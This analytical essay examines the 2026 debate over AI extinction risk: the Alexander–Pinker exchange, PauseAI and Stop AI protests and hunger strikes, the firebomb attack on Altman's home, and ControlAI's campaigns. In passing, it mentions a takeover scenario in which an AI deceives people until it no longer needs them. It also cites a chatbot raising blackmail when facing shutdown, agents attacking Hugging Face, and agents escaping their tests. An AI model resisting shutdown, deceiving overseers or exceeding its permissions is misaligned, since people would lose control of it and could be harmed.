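Pinker's second objection to the paperclip story in *Enlightenment Now* was that it required people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. This was a strong point in 2018, when few people could have said how AI companies would behave under pressure. IT之家 reports that by September 2026 he had admitted underestimating both how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. That admission weakens the objection considerably. Reckless companies could hand over one task after another to systems they have not tested properly, because their competitors are doing the same, without ever deciding to put AI in charge of everything.

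### Dependence on people, and the odds

The fullest scorecard of the exchange is a humorous one, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), published four days after Pinker's essay. Hollis Robbins judged the two men in Ayn Rand's voice and put Pinker ahead, two and a half points to one. One point she scored was Pinker's claim that AI's reliance on chips and electricity produced by people is insurance against an apocalypse. By her account, Alexander answered that he believes people will hand that power to the machines.

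Pinker is right about today's AI, which would soon stop working if it killed the people who run its power stations. But the scenario he quotes at the start of his November essay already allows for this. In it, the AI waits until alignment appears to have been solved, covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, and kills people only when it no longer needs them. Over the same years, people would come to depend more on machines, which would make the machines harder to switch off. An AI's need for people protects them only as long as they control the supply chain, so the two men disagree about whether people would keep that control when giving it up was profitable.

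They also disagree about whether anyone can put a number on the danger. Robbins gives Alexander's estimate as 25% to 30% and says that Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points". In his essay, Pinker put Alexander's estimate between one in five and one in three, and noted that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The one-in-three figure comes from a 2023 post and the one-in-five figure from a June 2026 post. That change partly supports Pinker's joke about moods, though a forecaster who never revised an estimate in three years of rapid progress would deserve less trust.

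The joke also weakens Pinker's own position. Calling a scenario preposterous means giving it a very low probability, and he has no better way to calculate that probability than Alexander does. If Alexander's lower figure were ten times too high, the risk would still be 2%, which is far more than most people would accept from a new kind of aircraft.

One passage in Pinker's essay is misleading about dates. He wrote that Alexander has not said when doom will come, but that the "AI 2027" team's most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now", and added that their medians were somewhat later. A reader could easily conclude that the team had expected everyone to be dead by about the end of 2027. But 2027 was the team's most likely year for AI to reach superhuman ability, and in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI releases its weapons in mid-2030.

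Alexander and Pinker then argued about whether machines can suffer. Robbins reports that Pinker called concern for their suffering "depraved", while Alexander pointed to a "pain vector", a pattern inside a model that corresponds to pain, and compared sceptics to surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. Alexander is right that experts have been badly wrong about who feels pain. But babies have nervous systems like those of adults, while a model trained on human writing would need some internal pattern for pain just to use the word correctly. Either man could be wrong about suffering and still be right about extinction, since a machine could kill people whether or not it felt anything.

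### Whether warnings of doom do harm

Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than the tone of the exchange suggests. IT之家 lists bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents as the dangers Pinker takes seriously. He wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control. In June, Alexander had called for better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Robbins thought both men wanted regulation and neither wanted a ban. But she reports that Alexander wants limits on computing power and would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails.

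Pinker thinks that talk of doom does nothing to reduce the dangers he accepts as real. He argued in *Enlightenment Now* that it could do harm, because people who expect the world to end may stop trying to improve it. A detailed critique of one section of his chapter on existential threats reproduces his evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". The critique argues that Pinker was wrong to say few writers on these risks had considered the psychological effects of such talk, and that some of them stress how good the future could be if humanity survives.

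The survey is weak evidence for Pinker's claim. Warnings of disaster may attract gloomy people rather than make people gloomy. Somebody who wants to look after their family can also sign a letter or vote for regulation. Tens of thousands of people have signed open letters about AI since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such warnings mainly produce resignation.

A better argument for Pinker is that warnings about superintelligence may have helped to create the companies now racing towards it. IT之家 reports that many of those driving the race to release products come from the group that has warned about the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both fit this description. If the warnings did help to create these companies, they may have done more damage than public despair. Alexander would have to show that they also produced enough safety research and regulation to make up for it, which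 nobody has a good way to measure.

### The dispute over conduct

Apart from these arguments, Alexander accused Pinker on X of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they should be laughed out of the room. Pinker apologised for any accidental offence and called Alexander's integrity inspiring. He wrote that he had never publicly criticised Alexander or called him names, and that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person.

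Alexander had complained about what Pinker said of "us", the people worried about AI, but Pinker's defence was mainly about what he had said of Alexander. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a statement in which Pinker did criticise the group. He wrote that discussions of AI as an existential threat were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and "real AI". He blamed a "bad epistemic habit" that the people involved shared with parts of the rationality and effective altruism communities, which he said had gone from preventing malaria to dreaming of a galaxy full of uploaded minds.

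Pinker's criticism is harsh, but most of it is about how the group reasons, which is a legitimate target. He said they make a couple of assumptions and then build a long chain of dubious ones. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project shared this criticism. His older remarks about maleness are also milder than Alexander's version. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, Pinker wrote that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He was explaining why he thought a mistaken idea appeals to people, which can't show that the idea is mistaken.

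Alexander has a stronger case about lifestyles. Singal calls the appeal to them "the Weirdo Argument" and admits that the rationality community is weird in plenty of ways, including polyamory and sex parties, but he thinks none of this helps anyone judge whether AI is dangerous. If Pinker approvingly shared such remarks with a large audience, he can't defend himself by saying that somebody else wrote them.

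Alexander then used Pinker's record against him, saying that Pinker had seemed to find further progress implausible at every stage, in 2019 around the time of GPT-2, in 2022 and in 2023. The 2022 example came from Gary Marcus, who had noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one to the two already there. Alexander had expected larger models to fix such mistakes and said that Pinker had guessed they would not, but GPT-4 could do the sum.

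In a 2023 interview with the Harvard Gazette, Pinker noted that a chatbot could not tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Alexander quotes him as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The quote allows for some improvement, so it doesn't support the charge that Pinker expected progress to stop. It still looks like a bad forecast, because by METR's measurements the length of the tasks that AI can complete has doubled every few months, which is exponential improvement.

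Pinker's past errors are a good reason to discount his sense of what AI will be unable to do, but they are little evidence about whether a more capable AI would want to harm anyone. He had also conceded that he had underestimated language models, ten days before Alexander pressed him about it. Alexander's reply would have been fairer if he had started from that concession and asked which of Pinker's other beliefs should change as a result.

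Alexander had once advised people not to take Pinker's views on AI so personally. His 2019 essay "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out", excerpted in a collection of quotations titled *Steven Pinker*, describes Pinker as "a black box" that produces ideas for readers to evaluate. Readers who find half of them false can discard those and keep the rest, so losing respect for him makes no sense. By 2026, however, Alexander wanted to watch him squirm. He could say that his earlier advice was for readers, who lose nothing by ignoring a bad idea, whereas a famous intellectual who ridicules a warning may affect whether governments act on it. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the warning being right, which the two men dispute.

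### What writing made possible

In a live debate, nobody in the audience could have checked on the spot that the killing in "AI 2027" happens in 2030, or that doubting exponential improvement is different from denying improvement. In writing, Alexander and Pinker could quote each other at length and link to the originals for readers to check. Alexander could also cite studies of animal intelligence that would have taken far too long to explain aloud.

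Writing also has disadvantages. Neither man could interrupt to ask for a direct answer, so Pinker never had to say on the spot where he expects AI's abilities to level off, and Alexander never had to say which experiments a superintelligence could do without. The replies also grew longer, from Pinker's letter, which takes about eight minutes to read, to his November essay, which takes more than six times as long. In a parody scorecard, Robbins took half a point off Pinker for needing fifty pages to say that intelligence is a mechanism. She complained that the public could see "a frightened man and a calm man" but had little idea what they were arguing about. Her scorecard shows that readers can turn an exchange of essays into a contest as easily as they can a debate.

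Pinker's preference for bets on verifiable predictions offers a way round both problems. He and Alexander could bet on whether AI agents will still be breaking out of their tests a year after companies adopt the oversight he recommends, or on whether an AI will, by an agreed date, complete a month-long research project without help. The first bet would test Pinker's confidence in safety engineering, and the second would test his doubts about extrapolation. They could write the terms of either bet in a paragraph and settle it without asking an audience who had won.

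## Street protest, hunger strikes and the dispute over violence

Protest groups ask people to demonstrate outside AI companies' offices, and some of their members have broken the law or gone on hunger strike. Critics connect this part of the movement with violence, especially since April 2026, when a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home.

### Four groups and their demands

PauseAI, which began in 2023, has groups in 17 countries campaigning for a pause in frontier AI development. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law (Morgan, 2026). Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had met through PauseAI, found the second rule too strict because they wanted to try civil disobedience, so they helped start Stop AI in San Francisco. Stop AI demands a permanent international ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning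 AI as capable as people at most mental tasks. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut, but the group says its resistance must be non-violent.

Stop the AI Race is led by Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who now makes films. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), the group has one demand, that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to a pause if all the others credibly do the same. This is much easier for a company to accept than Stop AI's ban, because the company wouldn't have to pause until its competitors agreed to. In a January interview, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind seemed open to a collective pause, answering "I think so". But a promise that depends on every other company may never take effect, and the demand doesn't specify what would make a commitment credible. Such promises would still be useful if they showed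 each company that the others were willing to stop.

Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped to start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug in Britain around the start of 2026. They want citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and discuss a question, to make legally binding decisions about how companies develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* notes that climate and economic campaigners have often asked for such assemblies but rarely made much progress. An assembly could decide against a pause, so somebody who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone has less reason to be satisfied with this demand than with the other three.

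Pull the Plug also uses direct action, which means disrupting an opponent's activities instead of asking officials to intervene. In autumn 2026 four of its activists went to a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was due to speak at a dinner. Two unfurled a banner and shouted while a third filmed, and staff wrestled them out of the door.

### How many people marched

The first protests were small. In May 2024 Wired found about 20 people at a PauseAI protest in London. When their chant reached the question of when they wanted safe AI, the protesters hesitated and somebody suggested "Later?", according to Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*. A PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 still drew only a few dozen people.

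On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Pull the Plug's notice for the event, *March Against The Machines*, advertised free food and a discussion in a church afterwards. Transformer gives an estimate of 300 people at the march's peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer described marching with "thousands of other people". The lower figures are more credible, since even the organisers did not claim thousands.

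In March, Trazzi organised a march in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported his figure of nearly 200 marchers and his claim that it was the biggest AI safety protest in US history. His next march there, on 11 July, was about twice as large. In November, PauseAI UK led another march in London, Yeni Şafak reported.

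| Date | City | Organiser | Attendance | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London | PauseAI | About 20 | Wired, quoted by Slashdot |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug for the day's total |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 400 | Financial Express |
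| November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds" | Yeni Şafak |

Attendance has grown since 2024, but it isn't clear whether the November march was larger than the February one, because "hundreds" could mean 250 or 900. All of these crowds are small compared with the number of people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Elmore, quoted in Transformer, said one reason is that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

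Many marchers have worries other than extinction. At the February march, people often mentioned the water and land that data centres use. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators carried a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. The organisers wanted this variety, and Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that people with different concerns had all concluded that AI should slow down. The attendance is therefore a poor measure of how many Londoners fear extinction. At the November march, which PauseAI UK organised alone, Yeni Şafak quoted three protesters, who all spoke about extinction.

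PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the week in September when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning, 681 people signed up, and PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin. The Guardian published the sign-up figures in October 2026, in an article that also appears as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

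The news very likely caused most of the increase, given the timing, though PauseAI's own protests that week may have added to it. Signing up takes a minute, and the Guardian's figures don't show how many of the 681 did anything more. Fournes said many existing volunteers had also decided to give the cause far more time. Joseph Miller, who suspended his Oxford doctorate to run PauseAI UK, found that people at a London Underground station came up to him every few minutes to talk. Most brought up schools and sloppy office work, and those who mentioned "killing everyone" were mainly young.

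### A blocked door and a jail sentence

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to prosecutors cited in CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties who had served short jail terms for protests on other issues. She became the first member of the group to stand trial in the city.

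Stop AI had hoped the trial would put the danger of extinction before a jury. In November 2025 an investigator for the public defender walked on stage at an event in San Francisco to serve Altman with a subpoena. Kaufmyn argued necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a greater harm, and Stuart Russell testified for her. In June 2026 the jury convicted her of four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly.

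The judge dismissed one of the four charges, interference with a business, because of concerns about free speech, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). He sentenced the Stop AI protester to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. She had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

Kaufmyn said the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans". But a juror could have believed everything Russell said about AI and still have convicted her. A necessity defence generally requires an immediate danger and no lawful way to prevent it, and the police had offered the protesters a lawful place to protest a few feet away.

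Kaufmyn's supporters think her jailing helped the cause. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, said she could go down in history as the Rosa Parks of AI risk, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. But Parks's arrest set off a boycott by tens of thousands of people, while about 20 came to the press conference where Stop AI announced Kaufmyn's sentence. She and her colleagues had already begun moving their protests from AI companies to City Hall because they believed legislators were the ones who could stop the companies.

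Fournes thinks that tactics such as gluing oneself to roads are "extremely counterproductive". He expects them to turn the public against the movement and give AI companies an opportunity to call its members criminals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, is more open to confrontation. She told Transformer that a radical group can help moderate groups by drawing attention to an issue. Her example is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group said it had failed. But her organisation's researchers credit it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win changes in policy.

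The example is only partly relevant to AI. Hardly anybody opposes insulating houses, so extra attention was likely to help. A ban on superintelligence has rich opponents who can also use the attention, and when protesters block a door, the coverage may be mostly about the blockade rather than the ban.

### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before after internal disputes, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He called on the company to stop its race towards general intelligence, and gave its staff a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. A few days after Reichstadter began, Trazzi started a similar fast outside Google DeepMind's London office, which lasted a week. Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, joined him.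 Sheremet told Dazed he had realised that the main problem was companies trying to build human-level AI as fast as possible, rather than a technical one.

Trazzi had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that the way to pressure a company is to get attention immediately, come back every day and be annoying, and he took Gandhi's fasts as his model. The hunger strikes attracted reporters from several publications. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded publicly, according to Morgan, and neither stopped its work.

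On 23 November 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began another fast outside Anthropic's headquarters to protest against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and each new version is better at making the next. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days. Callender was still there on 2 December, his tenth day, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

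Callender listed eight conditions, any one of which would end his fast, and TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) went through them. Four concern AI policy:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic halts all AI development and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI development.
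- California or the federal government uses executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement within its borders.

The other four conditions would let him stop without a concession. He would leave if he found a better use for his time, if somebody produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health fell below limits he had set. These conditions reduce the pressure on Anthropic, since the company knows he doesn't intend to fast to the death. They also make the protest safer and let him end it without feeling that he has given in.

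The warning label is Callender's most realistic demand because Anthropic could meet it alone. Before its shares went on sale on 19 November, the company had already told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". Callender could reasonably ask why customers should not see the same warning, although his label would also have to explain instrumental convergence and describe the attack on Hugging Face.

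A halt is much harder to win from one company. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* gives the usual objection, that if one laboratory stops using AI to improve AI, another will carry on. Callender's answer is the treaty, but Anthropic can't sign one, so a fast outside its headquarters pressures the wrong institution for that demand. He partly recognised this and asked Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom and request a special legislative session. Callender also said it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to fast for more than 40 days. That is probably true, but the company had not replied to a 30-day fast the year before.

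People who share the protesters' fears have disagreed about such methods. Leicht, who opposes a popular campaign, wrote of "perceived crackpot protesters" in the month of the first fasts. Trazzi, by contrast, complained that ordinary protests were too mild. Pho described a gap between how urgent advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. A person can be terrified of something and still think a drastic measure would make it worse, so this gap is not necessarily the sign of insincerity that some people take it for.

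### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

In autumn 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. The group had used slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All", but Hall thought that people who get too scared shut down. Under him, Stop AI began to talk about other issues besides extinction.

Kirchner, who was 27, was unhappy with the change and walked out of a planning meeting that November. He later came back and asked for access to the group's money. When the others refused, he struck Hall several times on the head. Hall says Kirchner told him, "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but the group expelled him. He disappeared and missed a court date. A member of Stop AI called the police to warn that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place.

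Stop AI expelled Kirchner, one of its founders, and reported him to the police, as critics would want. It says it knew of no specific threat, and no attack followed. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI said it had no connection with Kirchner or Stop AI. Kirchner was still missing three months later.

Friends said Kirchner had been under great stress and could not stop thinking that AI might hurt his sister. Kaufmyn thought he was depressed and had wanted to help him. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked people to act with care and to stop saying that AGI "may kill us all by 2027". His criticism is narrower than the claim that the movement incites attacks, and better supported, because people who knew Kirchner thought fear of a catastrophe was wearing him down, whatever he intended. Stop AI has since taken advice from members of Extinction Rebellion on how activists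 can look after one another.

### The attack on Altman's home

At about 3:40 on the morning of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate, but security staff put the fire out and nobody was hurt. Soon afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he smashed at the glass doors with a chair and told guards he wanted to burn down the building and kill the people inside. They also say he was carrying kerosene and an anti-AI document listing the names and addresses of AI executives.

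No court had tested these claims when Moreno-Gama appeared before a judge on 8 July. He faces state and federal charges and has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

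Two other reports from those months are weaker evidence of a wider plot. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and that they thought she might be a co-conspirator. Two days after the fire, somebody reportedly fired a shot from a car passing Altman's house, and police arrested two people. IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026) found no confirmed link between the two incidents.

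Moreno-Gama was connected to PauseAI through its server on the chat service Discord. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* says he was active there two years before the attack, but The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes a message of his from the December before it: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied that PauseAI would ban anyone who called for violence. PauseAI has since removed him from the server.

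The message could have been a call for protest or for violence, and the moderator evidently worried that it meant violence. PauseAI might have done better to ban him at once, although a ban would not have stopped him from doing anything in San Francisco. Being on a group's chat server is a weak form of membership, and the charges that Fox LA and ABC7 San Francisco describe concern his own actions, not PauseAI's.

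PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and Stop AI all condemned the attack. Stop AI said it did not condone "any violence whatsoever", according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*. Altman first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile of him. In a blog post with a photograph of his family, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down both their language and their tactics.

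### Whether talk of extinction invites violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who often criticises the movement, blamed its language. She told Fortune (2026) that when people such as Yudkowsky insist that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. She thinks apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers who are looking for a purpose, even without explicit calls for violence.

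Other critics say that Yudkowsky did call for violence. In his March 2023 TIME article, he wrote that governments enforcing his proposed moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war between countries less than a breach of it. Some readers took this as a call to bomb AI companies.

Yudkowsky answers that he was describing how states would enforce an agreement. Every law ultimately depends on the state's willingness to use force, and he thought it more honest to say so than to propose a treaty without mentioning what would happen to a country that ignored it. He rejects violence by individuals, and said so again when 47F pressed him in their debate. Someone can support enforcement by states and still oppose private violence, just as one can want the police to arrest burglars without approving of citizens shooting them.

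This is a good answer to the charge that he advocated terrorism, but it doesn't address Weiss-Blatt's argument about what frightened people do with the prediction. A reader who believes that everyone will soon die and that governments won't act may decide to act alone, no matter how carefully Yudkowsky limits the use of force to states.

Moreno-Gama's writing gives her argument some support. Between January and March he published six long posts. One of them, "A Eulogy for Man", warned that AI would cause human extinction and praised a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas. If he did throw the bomb, it would be hard to argue that fear of extinction played no part. But if he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, it is harder to tell how much the fear contributed. People with psychosis often build their delusions from whatever frightening subject is at hand, and without AI he might have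 fixed on something else. Tens of thousands of people have signed letters about the same danger, and hardly any of them are known to have attacked anyone.

People also attack the AI industry for reasons other than the risk of extinction. The Guardian reported in October that a gunman had fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician in April over plans for a data centre. Anarchist and far-left groups protesting about AI and the climate have claimed attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany. In September vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and graffiti there read "burn the data centers". Extinction was probably not their main grievance, since Mila's founder, Bengio, has done so much to publicise that risk.

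Even if Weiss-Blatt is right about the effect, advocates who believe the danger is real can't be expected to keep quiet about it, just as doctors wouldn't hide an epidemic because the news might disturb someone. They can avoid claiming more certainty than they have or naming a year by which everyone will be dead, and they can give frightened people something lawful to do. Marches may help with the last. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who filmed the protest at the London hotel, told the Guardian that she wanted to show people they don't have to feel powerless.

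Advocates also have practical reasons to discourage attacks. Injuring one executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors, and a treaty needs the support of governments that would be reluctant to appear to reward terrorism. Rogers thinks violence can bring down a whole movement by tainting everybody in it. These are good reasons for most people, but they may not persuade somebody who is acutely ill. A friend or moderator who notices the change in that person is likely to matter more than an argument.

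Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in April against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology violently. By October he thought it quite likely that anti-AI violence would become more prominent. He expects more people to turn to it if governments ignore demands for accountability and democratic control of AI. His explanation and Weiss-Blatt's could both be right. Hers implies that advocates should speak less alarmingly, which they can do on their own, while his implies that governments should respond to the peaceful groups.

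## Paid video campaigns and the argument over building a mass movement

Street protests over AI have drawn a few hundred people at most. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, reaches far larger audiences by paying popular video makers to explain the danger. It also briefs politicians one at a time. People who share ControlAI's fears disagree about campaigns like this, because some think a mass movement would make good AI policy less likely.

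### Why ControlAI pays video makers

Andrea Miotti, who used to work at the AI safety company Conjecture, founded ControlAI in October 2023. The group campaigned against deepfakes in its first year, but since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on the risk of human extinction from AI. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain why in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They believe that most people, including most politicians, have never heard that leading AI scientists fear extinction, and that people find the danger easy to grasp once somebody describes it plainly.

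ControlAI got far more views by sponsoring videos on other YouTube channels than by posting on its own. Its channel's videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode ControlAI sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, got 1.8 million. By January 2026 the group had worked on 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers combined, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

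Sponsorship of this kind is common. Axios' *YouTube sponsorships surge 54% as brands bet on creators* (2025) counted 65,759 sponsored videos in the first half of 2025, with 19.1 billion views, or about 290,000 each. ControlAI's two best-known videos got roughly six times as many views as that average.

### What a view is worth

A view shows that somebody played a video, but not whether they stayed for the argument, believed it or remembered it a week later. Many SciShow viewers would have watched whatever the channel published that day, so the 1.8 million views are better evidence of Green's popularity than of the appeal of ControlAI's message.

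View counts also depend heavily on packaging. Drew Spartz, who makes AI safety videos on his own channel, covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot, faced with a shutdown, raised the possibility of blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views.

Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI estimate that the average person needs to see each key message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. They want a budget of $50 million a year, including $16 million for advertising. On their most cautious assumptions about prices, that would be enough to show every American adult about three adverts, fewer than their minimum. They would therefore target a smaller group, such as a tenth of adults, who would each see about 30.

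Messages to politicians are better evidence of support than video views, because sending one takes some effort. Supporters have sent more than 200,000 through ControlAI's website, most of them in the United States. About 30,000 people sent them, an average of nearly seven each, so there are far fewer supporters than messages. About 2% of ControlAI's subscribers respond when it emails them to ask for action. If it reached its target of two million subscribers and kept that rate, one email would produce about 40,000 responses, or around 90 for each district in the House of Representatives. A congressional office would notice that many, but people recruited through adverts may be less committed than those who found the group themselves.

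### The parliamentary campaign

ControlAI began contacting British politicians in late 2024, with no connections in Parliament and about three staff working on the effort. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, therefore supported the campaign.

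ControlAI's own pages give different totals. A copy of its *Campaign Statement* from May gave "100+", and in August its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, gave "over 125 UK lawmakers". Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 at the end of July. These figures are compatible, but because they are rounded, it is hard to tell whether recruitment continued over the summer.

The supporters agreed to less than ControlAI wants. In their statement, they refer to the experts' warnings about extinction and declare that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but they don't ask for a ban. A Labour MP could sign the statement simply to hold a Labour government to that promise.

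The recruitment was still fast. lgonza and the co-author compare it with eight other British campaigns, including Zero Hour, a climate group that won 246 parliamentary supporters in five and a half years. They belong to a community that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they acknowledge. They report that nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed up after a briefing. That is impressive, though politicians who agree to a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the request.

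Little of this support came from the public campaign. British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten supporters. Most of the others came from private conversations. ControlAI's best British result came from a method close to traditional lobbying, although the group is often cited as an example of taking the argument to the public.

ControlAI had much less access to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so these figures don't prove undue influence, but they show why winning over backbenchers might not change government policy.

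### Who pays, and what viewers know

ControlAI asks wealthy donors for gifts of $100,000 or more. Its American arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that can lobby freely and doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Since 2025, the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, supports creators who normally cover other subjects. It required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, so they could cover job losses instead of extinction.

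ControlAI is open about sponsoring videos, and YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion. But a short notice doesn't show how much the sponsor paid or whether it could change the script. Miotti and colleagues call their 14 collaborations "a mix of paid and free" without separating the two. On its home page, ControlAI says it briefs creators and helps them make educational content, but doesn't mention payment. ControlAI could answer most reasonable complaints by listing the paid videos and the terms of each deal.

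Some of the scrutiny comes from other creators. UTS (2026) reports that several YouTubers criticised Johnny Harris, a former Vox journalist, over his accuracy, his sources and his disclosure of commercial ties. He changed his practices and began linking to his sources.

Green's case is awkward for both sides. He said he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He leans towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he added that he is a very optimistic person. ControlAI had evidently not bought his opinion, but viewers who took the SciShow episode seriously because they trust Green were hearing a warning that he only partly shares.

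David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology. Andreessen has called efforts to publicise the risks "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Funders do pay for such efforts, and some of the sources are private, so the complaint about accountability is fair. The claim that this money created the public's alarm is much weaker. If it had, people should worry most about existential risk, the danger the campaigners pay to publicise. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships. The finding is more credible because it was unwelcome to the group that published it.

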